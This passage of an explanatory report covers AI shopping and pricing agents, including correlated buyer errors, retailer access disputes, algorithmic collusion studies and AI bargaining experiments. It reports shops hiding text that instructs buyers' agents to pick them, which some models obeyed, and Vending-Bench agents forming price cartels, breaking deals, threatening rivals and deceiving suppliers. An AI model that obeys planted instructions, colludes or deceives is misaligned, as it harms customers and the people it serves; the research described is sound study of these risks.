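The agents also rarely waited for a second offer. Depending on the model, they accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues found that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The customer loses nothing if the agent takes the first of several equal offers, but an agent that doesn't wait can't check whether they are equal. A business in such a market may gain more by replying faster than by lowering its price. The shop in the first example would then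 have no reason to cut its price to $450, since the agents would have bought before they saw another shop's price.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design may explain part of this. They suspect that long lists hurt because the agents start more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer. Requiring agents to collect three proposals before paying might fix much of the problem. A business's position in the search results, by contrast, hardly affected the choices of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both models had shown clear position effects on the mock shopping site. So an agent's biases depend on the market's design as well as on the model.

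Some businesses in the simulation cheated by claiming fake awards or hiding text that instructed the customer's agent to choose them. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to businesses that hid such instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected by any of the tricks.

### Independent and shared errors

A wrong purchase harms the household that made it regardless of what other households do, but its effect on prices depends on whether other agents make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average zero (see the first section).

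Suppose that *n* households each have an agent that buys their coffee. In any month an agent spends somewhat more or less than its household would have wanted. These errors average zero and have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of *s* = $10. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' errors, so that *r* = 0 if they are unrelated and *r* = 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error, which is its standard deviation squared, is then

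*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

To see why, add up the errors of all *n* agents. The variance of the total consists of *n* individual variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the formula. For 10,000 households it produces these figures:

| Correlation (*r*) | Standard deviation of the average error | The same error over all households |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.10 | $1,000 |
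| 0.01 | $1.00 | about $10,000 |
| 0.2 | $4.47 | about $44,700 |

Adding buyers shrinks the (1 − *r*)/*n* part of the formula but leaves *r* unchanged. With a correlation of 0.2, a million households would still have an average error of about $4.47, the same as five households whose agents err independently. Among 10,000 households, even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in practice, makes the average error about ten times as large as it would be with no correlation.

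If the AI agents' errors are independent, coffee sellers see almost exactly the demand that households would have chosen for themselves. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 households together could easily spend $44,700 too much in a month. The price would rise and growers might plant more coffee, although nobody wanted more. A grower can't tell from the price alone whether the change came from people's tastes or from a popular AI model.

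The other two conditions can also fail. If agents favor one marketplace and overspend there by $3 on average, adding more households won't average the $3 away. And even if each household is small, the market may react as it would to a single very large buyer if one model chooses for a million of them.

None of the experiments measures *r*, but they suggest it isn't zero. Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. In a real market, every household using that model would have changed its buying habits at once. A mixture of models should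 lower the correlation, though models from different companies may still share some preferences. Approval requirements and spending limits don't help much, because a customer who approves a reasonable purchase can't see that a million others are approving the same one.

### How wrong choices can lower prices

Shared mistakes can leave consumers better off. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Dai and Koh (2024), who found that distorted choices can lower prices enough to outweigh the harm from the mistakes. The distortion changes how demand responds to price, so a seller that can set its own price may prefer a lower one.

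In an invented example, a single seller offers an app that costs nothing to copy. Six customers value it at $100 and four at $50. The seller can charge $100 and earn $600 from six sales, or charge $50 and earn $500 from ten. It charges $100, so six customers pay exactly what the app is worth to them and the other four go without.

Now suppose agents do the buying, and two of them wrongly estimate that the app is worth only $50 to their owners. At $100 the seller would make four sales and earn $400, so it charges $50 instead and earns $500. All ten customers get the app, and the six who value it at $100 each gain $50. Four of those six have accurate agents and gain because the other two customers' agents made mistakes.

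The example works only if the seller has some power over its price. If competition has already pushed the price down to cost, the seller has no margin to give up, and the agents' mistakes only do harm. Agents that overvalue the app could instead push its price up. The result is also consistent with the worry about prices as signals, since the app's price halved even though nobody's wishes had changed.

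### The dispute over access

Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, doesn't allow outside agents to shop on its site. It blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, less than two weeks after Muse launched on 8 September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Meta had said that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Amazon also runs its own agents, including Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' shops for Amazon's customers. Amazon says Buy for Me identifies itself, as Amazon wants Muse to do, and lets brands opt out.

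But Amazon could also lose advertising revenue if agents bypass its adverts. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue. UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*, relaying a report in Fortune, lists advertising and search results among the main issues in Amazon's talks with Meta about ending the block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said outside agents could be welcome in return for a "fair exchange of value". The talks had produced no agreement by late November.

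The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site. Perplexity argued that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with".

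An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. The case depended on an anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without permission. The court's view was that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon through the agent, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). In September, the court left its ruling in place.

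The lawsuit continued, and Amazon amended its complaint to allege that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what Perplexity had told the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a judge trimmed the amended complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon may also still be able to argue that agents break its terms of service. The appeals court had lifted a ban on Perplexity without ordering Amazon to admit any agent, so Amazon could still block Muse by technical means a few weeks later.

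Open protocols would make it easier for shops to give AI agents access. Google has announced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Guo and colleagues describe as a way to standardise dealings between AI services, shops and payment providers. A small shop could follow one standard instead of building a separate connection for every agent. But shops could still refuse agents, and somebody would still have to decide the order in which products appear. The tests with plain lists suggest that this order would keep influencing what agents buy.

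### When the agent's provider sells advertising

An agent that skips Amazon's adverts may still show adverts of its own. Shahidi and colleagues expect some providers to give agents away and fund them with advertising, as search engines do. (Andrey Fradkin, a co-author, works for Amazon, though the chapter gives only the authors' own views.) The chapter distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents, which a customer takes from shop to shop, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's agent may steer the customer towards whatever earns the platform most. A bring-your-own agent should serve her better, but its provider may also be tempted to steer her if it sells ranking or advertising.

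The provider would probably gain the most. If a higher place lets a seller charge much more without losing sales, sellers will bid heavily against each other for first place, and much of the benefit will go to the provider. The winning seller may raise its price to recover what it paid, and the customer may get a worse product, because the highest bidder may not sell the television that suits her. A provider that sells first place also has less reason to train its agent not to favour the product in that place.

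There is some evidence that a chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored eBooks substantially more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books appeared as placements in ordinary search results. The researchers then let participants keep the book or take $1 instead, and found no significant sign that those who had used the chatbot valued their books less. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, whereas real sponsors choose to buy promotion, and those with the largest profit margins can afford to pay the most for it.

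Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, expects to earn a small commission on Muse's transactions. If every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would have no reason to favor any one shop, but it would earn more from a $480 television than from a $400 one. A subscription would remove the incentive to sell more expensive products, for customers willing to pay for it. Paid ranking would be the hardest arrangement for a customer to detect. The agents in the mock shop penalized products labeled "Sponsored", but an agent that ranks products for money can leave the label off, and its customer may see only the television it asks her to approve.

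## How AI sellers set prices, and when they collude

Sellers automated their pricing well before shoppers had agents. In 2015, more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon products used pricing software, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Firms are now starting to use language models to set prices too. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace, among the firms that have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

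Economists worry that such programs may keep prices above the competitive level even if no owner asks them to. They call this *algorithmic collusion*.

### Why a rival holds prices down

Suppose two neighbouring kiosks sell different drinks, each of which costs the kiosk $1. A passing customer buys one drink or none. The share of customers who buy from the first kiosk is

*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1), where *x*₁ = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25)

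and *p*₁ is the first kiosk's price. The 2 is the drink's quality, and the 0.25 measures how different the two drinks are. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, which has a value of 0 (and e⁰ = 1). Economists call this formula logit demand. Calvano and colleagues used it with these same numbers.

If both kiosks charge $1.80, each earns about 33 cents per passing customer. One kiosk can earn 36 cents by cutting its price to $1.61. The other's best reply is then about $1.53, which gives the first a reason to cut again. Further cuts stop being profitable at about $1.47, where neither kiosk can earn more by changing only its own price. This is the *competitive price*, which in theory both kiosks would charge if they set their prices only once. Someone who owned both kiosks would charge about $1.92.

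Calvano and colleagues measured collusion with a profit index:

*D* = (profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 if the sellers earn what competition would give them and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist.

| Price at both kiosks | Customers who buy nothing | Profit per kiosk, per passing customer | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | 6% | $0.223 | 0 |
| $1.80 | 18% | $0.327 | 0.9 |
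| $1.92 | 27% | $0.337 | 1 |
| $2.40 | 71% | $0.201 | −0.2 |

The last row shows that high prices do not always bring high profits. At $2.40, the kiosks lose so many customers that they would earn more by competing.

Two kiosks that compete every day can hold the price at $1.80 without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. If one kiosk cuts its price to $1.61, it gains 3.7 cents per customer that day. But if the other retaliates the next day and both charge $1.47 for a day, the first kiosk loses 10.4 cents, nearly three times what it gained. If each expects the other to retaliate, neither cuts its price.

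### How simple programs learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could learn this by themselves. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, in this case the pair of prices from the previous round, and each column is a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

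A cell, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. Profit counts for 5% less with each round of delay. After every round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [profit + 0.95 × best *Q* in the new situation]

The learning rate, *α*, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Suppose that both kiosks charged $1.80 last round, and that the first kiosk's program values staying there at 6.53 and a cut to $1.61 at 6.60. It makes the cut and earns 0.364. But the rival tends to retaliate in the situation that follows, so the best cell there is worth only 6.00. With *α* = 0.15, the new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 6.60 + 0.15 × (0.364 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.52. The cut now looks slightly worse than staying at $1.80. (The estimates are invented, but the profit is the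 one from the kiosk market.)

At first the programs chose prices at random, then gradually relied more on their tables. They had no information about demand and could not communicate. In 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, *D* averaged 0.85, and it stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program responded by lowering its price to about $1.54. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The punishment was milder than it could have been, since prices stayed above $1.47. The cut still lowered the forced program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

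Programs that gave little weight to future profits, or had no memory of past prices and so couldn't retaliate, priced close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on retaliation. The experiment's obvious weakness is how long the programs took to settle. In one typical setting they needed an average of 850,000 rounds, which is about eight years at one price change every five minutes, though their profits began to rise much earlier.

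### Language models as sellers

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about business before it sets its first price. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes for itself to use in the next round. The instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority. They didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was also a program.

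The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One told the seller not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive price with both versions, but they were substantially higher with the wording about profitability, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The information about lower prices doesn't explain the difference, because sellers who weren't given it still answered correctly when the researchers asked them about the effect of a lower price.

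The sellers' notes suggest a reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one, and more of these came from sellers with the wording about profitability. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price rose by about 4 cents on average (the monopoly price was $1.92). A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. These effects are small, but they show that the notes influenced the price and didn't just justify it afterwards.

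GPT-4 is now a very old model, but Fish and colleagues found that the results held for GPT-5.2, and *Sticky Collusion* (2026) repeated the experiment on a small scale with GPT-6-Luna. In three of five markets, both sellers settled into a range around the monopoly price after 13 to 23 rounds, which would take up to about three weeks with one price change a day. In the other two markets, prices stayed above the monopoly price. This hurts customers, but it may be a mistake rather than collusion, since prices that high also reduce the sellers' profits. The instructions included a price ceiling well above the monopoly price, and new sellers tended to start near that ceiling.

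A firm might also end up with collusive instructions that nobody wrote. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated process revised the sellers' instructions to increase profit. The sellers' prices became steadier, their profits moved closer to a monopolist's, and the revised instructions worked in new market configurations. A firm that tunes its pricing agent this way would see only that its profits had risen.

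### Agents that can write to each other

Fish's sellers could communicate only through their prices, but real agents can send emails. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, lets them email each other in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which competing agents run vending machines at the same location and set their own prices. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the website Claude World.

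A later series had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 as the sellers. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it also cut its price to $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulation's management that a rival had broken the agreement.

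Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs and broke 11 agreements. It also offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

Collusion varied by model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected a proposal to raise prices together as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in any of four games, though all three deceived their suppliers (Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026)).

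So a firm can't assume that the next version of a model will set prices as the last one did. It is hard to conclude much else from a handful of games. The researchers consider the results closer to anecdotes than to a reliable comparison of models, and the models recognized that they were in a simulation. The games do show that a message channel changes the kind of collusion. An email proposing a minimum price is ordinary price-fixing, and it leaves a record.

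### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German filling stations, which began to adopt pricing software in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), had detailed price data but no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in behaviour, such as changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals.

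After adopting the software, stations with competitors nearby earned higher margins, but stations without them didn't. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped owners understand their customers, because stations without competitors would have benefited too.

In the 2020 working paper, margins rose by an average of 9% at stations with competitors. Where there were only two stations and both had adopted pricing programs, margins rose 28%. That rise began only about a year after the second station adopted, which would fit programs that were slowly learning. The margin is only a small part of the pump price, however. If it were 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents.

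Nobody outside the firms knows exactly which programs these stations ran, so the study can't show whether the programs punished price cuts. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and those that expected their margins to rise may have been more likely to adopt it. The researchers tried to correct for this by using the adoption decisions of each brand's other stations. The study covers specialised petrol-pricing software, and there is no comparable field study of language models.

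### Punishment or poor learning

Abada and Lambin (2023), whose work Hadfield and Koh discuss, question whether Q-learning programs charge high prices because they have learned to punish. They suggest that the programs explore too little. A program may settle on $1.80 because it stopped experimenting before it discovered that a lower price would earn more. When Abada and Lambin forced the programs to explore more, prices moved towards the competitive level.

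The disagreement matters because it affects whether we should expect better software to reduce the problem. If a program has merely overlooked a profitable price cut, its owner would earn more with a better program, so the problem should shrink as software improves. But if the rival would punish the cut, the owner has no reason to change anything.

In Calvano's main experiment, about half the sessions ended with each program doing the best it could against the other. Across all sessions, a program gave up only about 0.2% of its possible profit on average, so most programs had not overlooked much, given how their rivals behaved. This doesn't refute Abada and Lambin, because if the programs had explored more, their rivals might have learned to behave differently. But forced exploration is an ambiguous test, because random price cuts by one program make it harder for the other to learn anything,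 including how to collude.

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. In an older study by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, programs chose quantities instead of prices. Programs without memory held back output, which raises prices, even though they could not punish rivals. They held back even more than programs that could punish.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how a seller would respond to a price cut, but that researchers studying language models have mostly inferred this from correlations between the sellers' past prices, or from what the models write. In Fish's experiment, when one seller charged 10 cents less than usual, the other charged about 1 cent less in the next round with the wording about profitability, and about 0.2 cents less with the other wording. Even at the higher rate, a seller would lower its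 price by only about 2 cents if its rival cut from $1.80 to $1.61. Calvano's programs lowered theirs by 24 cents after a cut of similar size.

A 2-cent response would probably leave the price cut profitable. The sellers may still respond more strongly to a large, deliberate cut than to the small changes in ordinary play. GPT-4 may also have kept its prices high to avoid a price war that its rival would never have started. The evidence that Q-learning programs punish price cuts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that language models do, even though the language models raised their prices far sooner.

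### More sellers and different programs

Most markets have more than two sellers, and collusion is harder with more sellers. Calvano and colleagues repeated their experiment with three and four sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested up to five, using language models that placed a high value on future profits.

| Sellers | Q-learning: profit index *D* | Language models: price rise |
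|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 11% |
| 5 | not tested | 3% |

The columns measure different things, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. The jump at three language models is odd, but the effect almost disappeared with five. If that holds in real markets, the danger is greatest where customers have only a few sellers to choose from, as with petrol in a small town.

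Using different pricing programs can also prevent collusion. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* matched a Q-learning program against a language model, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds. But Fish and colleagues report that their results held when the two firms used different pricing agents. The findings may differ because the researchers paired different agents, so variety alone is not a reliable safeguard.

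Using the same model was not enough to keep sellers colluding in *Sticky Collusion*. Some worry that sellers will collude because they all buy their agents from the same company, and two copies of one model may well reason alike, so that each starts high and correctly expects the other to do the same. But after three pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers had settled into collusion, the researchers replaced one seller in each pair with a fresh copy of the same model, which lacked its predecessor's history with the rival. Both sellers then priced within the collusive range in only 9 of 30 rounds, compared with all 30 when nobody was replaced. Customers didn't benefit, because the newcomers started with even higher prices.

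Calvano's programs also learned to collude with a particular partner. When the researchers paired each trained program with one it hadn't trained with, *D* fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. A shared model may therefore make collusion easier, but it doesn't guarantee it. Collusion doesn't require a shared model either, since models from three different companies joined the cartel in Vending-Bench Arena.

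Sellers that use the same model can share its errors, as AI buyers can. One update that makes the model less likely to cut prices could raise prices at thousands of shops in the same week, without any collusion.

### What competition law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some contact between firms. A shopkeeper who sees a rival's price and independently decides to match it breaks neither law. If two programs do the same and settle at $1.80, there may be no agreement to prosecute, even though customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

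Owners may not know that their AI agents are colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered that it would not. A careful merchant could ask the same question, believe the answer, and still end up with collusive prices. It is hard to say what that merchant should have done differently. A columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, once feared that the law couldn't reach pricing programs but now worries that it may reach too far.

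The largest American cases concern a simpler arrangement, in which competitors give their data to the same company. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that landlords who should have competed were sharing private data on rents and vacancies through the software. In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing or pay a fine. By then, landlords and other defendants had also agreed to pay tenants more than $140 million in separate lawsuits.

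In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for a group of Las Vegas hotels, finding that competitors don't violate the Sherman Act merely by licensing the same pricing software.

Two states have since passed stricter laws:

- California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning those that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. A firm may not use one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive its early stages.
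- New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and recommends prices. RealPage sued to block it in November 2025, arguing that the law restricts free speech.

Neither law clearly covers Fish's experiment. If two rival drinks sellers in California use the same model, they might well be using a common pricing algorithm. But if each seller chose the model independently and nobody coerced anyone, a court would still have to find an agreement.

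In a 2026 speech, which Fish and colleagues quote, the US Justice Department official Daniel Glad warned firms against blaming their software: "'The model did it' is not compliance." He also said that a firm can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. That standard is hard to meet with a language model, because even its developers can't fully explain its decisions.

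### Testing programs, rewarding cuts and limiting data

Investigators can rerun a pricing program, which they can't do with a human suspect. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulation of its market. A natural test would be the forced price cut, in which investigators lower the rival's price for one round and see whether the program retaliates hard enough to make the cut unprofitable. Retaliation alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does. Investigators would have to check that the program cut its price further than its own immediate profit justified, and that prices later rose again.

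For language models, investigators would need the exact version, the instructions and the seller's saved notes, since each can change the price. They would also have to test how the agent behaves, not just ask about its intentions. Banning suspicious wording wouldn't achieve much, because even the harmless-sounding sentence "don't undermine profitability" raised prices.

Marketplaces could instead make price cuts more rewarding. Suppose a platform shows customers only the cheaper of the two drinks, or both if their prices are equal. A kiosk that cuts its price from $1.80 to $1.79 would raise its profit from 33 to 55 cents per customer. But retaliation would also hurt more, since a price war for the only place on the page could push prices down to cost. Stronger competition for customers therefore doesn't always prevent collusion. When Calvano and colleagues made the two products identical,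 so that customers always chose the cheaper one, *D* was still above 0.77.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) tested such rules on Q-learning programs. They found that the platform may need to take past prices into account and treat sellers unequally, for example by continuing to favour a seller that has cut its price. A rival then can't win the customers back by matching the cut, so its retaliation is less effective. Platforms may not want to do this, because one that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more from high prices, although low prices also attract customers. Whatever the platform's rules, a price cut won't win over buyers' agents that take the first offer.

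*Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. A rule that relies on the platform to police its sellers would fail in that case, because the platform profits too.

Limits on shared data, like those in the RealPage settlement, cover private information that passes through a common supplier. They wouldn't have affected the sellers in Calvano's or Fish's studies, who saw only their own results and each other's prices. Hiding competitors' prices would make it harder for sellers to notice and punish a price cut, but on most websites it would also hide those prices from the customers and agents who compare them.

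## Bargaining and contracts between AI agents

The shops in the last two sections set a price that the buyer could only accept or refuse. People negotiate over many other things, such as used cars, salaries and supply contracts, and some firms already use software for part of the negotiating. In 2022, Walmart began using an automated system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't have handled one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*).

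### The advantage of a stubborn negotiator

Suppose a woman would sell her bicycle for anything above $300, and a man would pay up to $400 for it. A deal creates a gain of $100, and the price determines how they divide it. At $350, each gains $50.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a principal can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than she is. Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at $400 and knows that the seller's agent won't go below $360. He will pay $360 rather than go without the bicycle, because he is still $40 better off. A principal can't choose the preferences of a person she hires very precisely, but Hadfield and Koh note that she could, in theory, choose an AI agent's preferences almost freely.

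They describe this as a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' preferences and then the agents bargain. Suppose each side can choose a flexible agent or one that accepts no less than $60 of the $100. Each cell of the table shows the seller's gain, then the buyer's.

| | Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer's agent insists on $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is flexible | $50, $50 | $40, $60 |
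| Seller's agent insists on $60 | $60, $40 | $0, $0 |

If both insist, the seller's agent refuses any price below $360 and the buyer's agent refuses any price above $340. They make no deal, although both owners would have gained from any price between $300 and $400. Each owner's choice was still reasonable, because insisting is the best choice against a flexible agent.

If neither side can predict the other, the game is in equilibrium when each side insists one time in five. Both kinds of agent then earn $48 on average, so nobody has a reason to change, and the deal fails 4% of the time. If the stubborn agents demand $90 instead of $60, each side insists four times in five at equilibrium, the deal fails 64% of the time, and the average gain drops to $18. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to design agents' preferences could cause this kind of "race to the bottom".

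But stubbornness works only if the other side believes in it. Any agent can claim that its owner forbids a price below $360, and an owner who can change the instructions during the negotiation isn't bound by them.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI bargaining with real people and their belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene until the end.

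The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then exchanged the goods, and one received the same model of snowboard he already owned. Participants rated the fairness of the deals at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). That is a good result, but the average could include some deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

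Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user roughly an eighth of the price. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

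People with the weaker model, Haiku, don't seem to have noticed. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. These participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered. An ordinary customer sees only her own deal, so she would be even less likely to notice.

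Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, which made no clear difference. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but their opening prices were also about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the gap. Buyers who did so didn't pay less. This is consistent with Schelling, because an agent can bargain aggressively and still give in.

### Expensive mistakes

The gap between models may matter more for expensive purchases. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. When two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bargained, the average price was $1.42 million, a figure clearly dominated by the houses. Compared with that average, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more (up to about $30,000) when buying from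 DeepSeek-R1 and received 7% to 14% less when selling to it.

Sellers therefore lost much more than buyers by using a weak agent, whereas in Project Deal the two losses were about equal. The models also differed more in ability than those in Project Deal, since the weakest was GPT-3.5, which was already very old. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a customer would lose today by choosing a cheaper agent.

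Some agents made mistakes that a person would rarely make. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in almost 12% of cases, while most of the stronger models did so in less than 3%. When selling, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes agreed to prices below cost. Other buying agents kept pushing for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the negotiation reached the 30-round limit.

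Several of the weaker models even paid more than the listed retail price. This often happened when the seller asked about the budget early and the buyer's agent revealed it, against its instructions. The seller then raised its price towards the budget, and the buyer's agent accepted.

A large budget also made agents bargain less. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points higher with the smallest budgets than with the largest. Part of this difference is automatic, because an agent with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget.

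This complicates the spending limits described earlier. If a customer would pay up to $500 for a television, she could have her payment company enforce $500 but tell her agent that the budget is $430. The agent then can't reveal her real limit, and it has a reason to keep bargaining. She will lose some deals between $430 and $500 that she would have accepted, which is the same trade-off the seller of the bicycle makes.

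### A tournament of instructions

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, who compared models, Vaccaro and colleagues compared instructions. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and bargained with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often than colder agents, but on worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents still did better overall because far fewer of their negotiations failed.

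Those two negotiations covered several issues, so the agents had more to gain by agreeing. A tenant who cares mostly about the rent, for example, can accept the moving date the landlord wants in exchange for a lower rent. The negotiation over the chair covered only the price, so either side could gain only at the other's expense.

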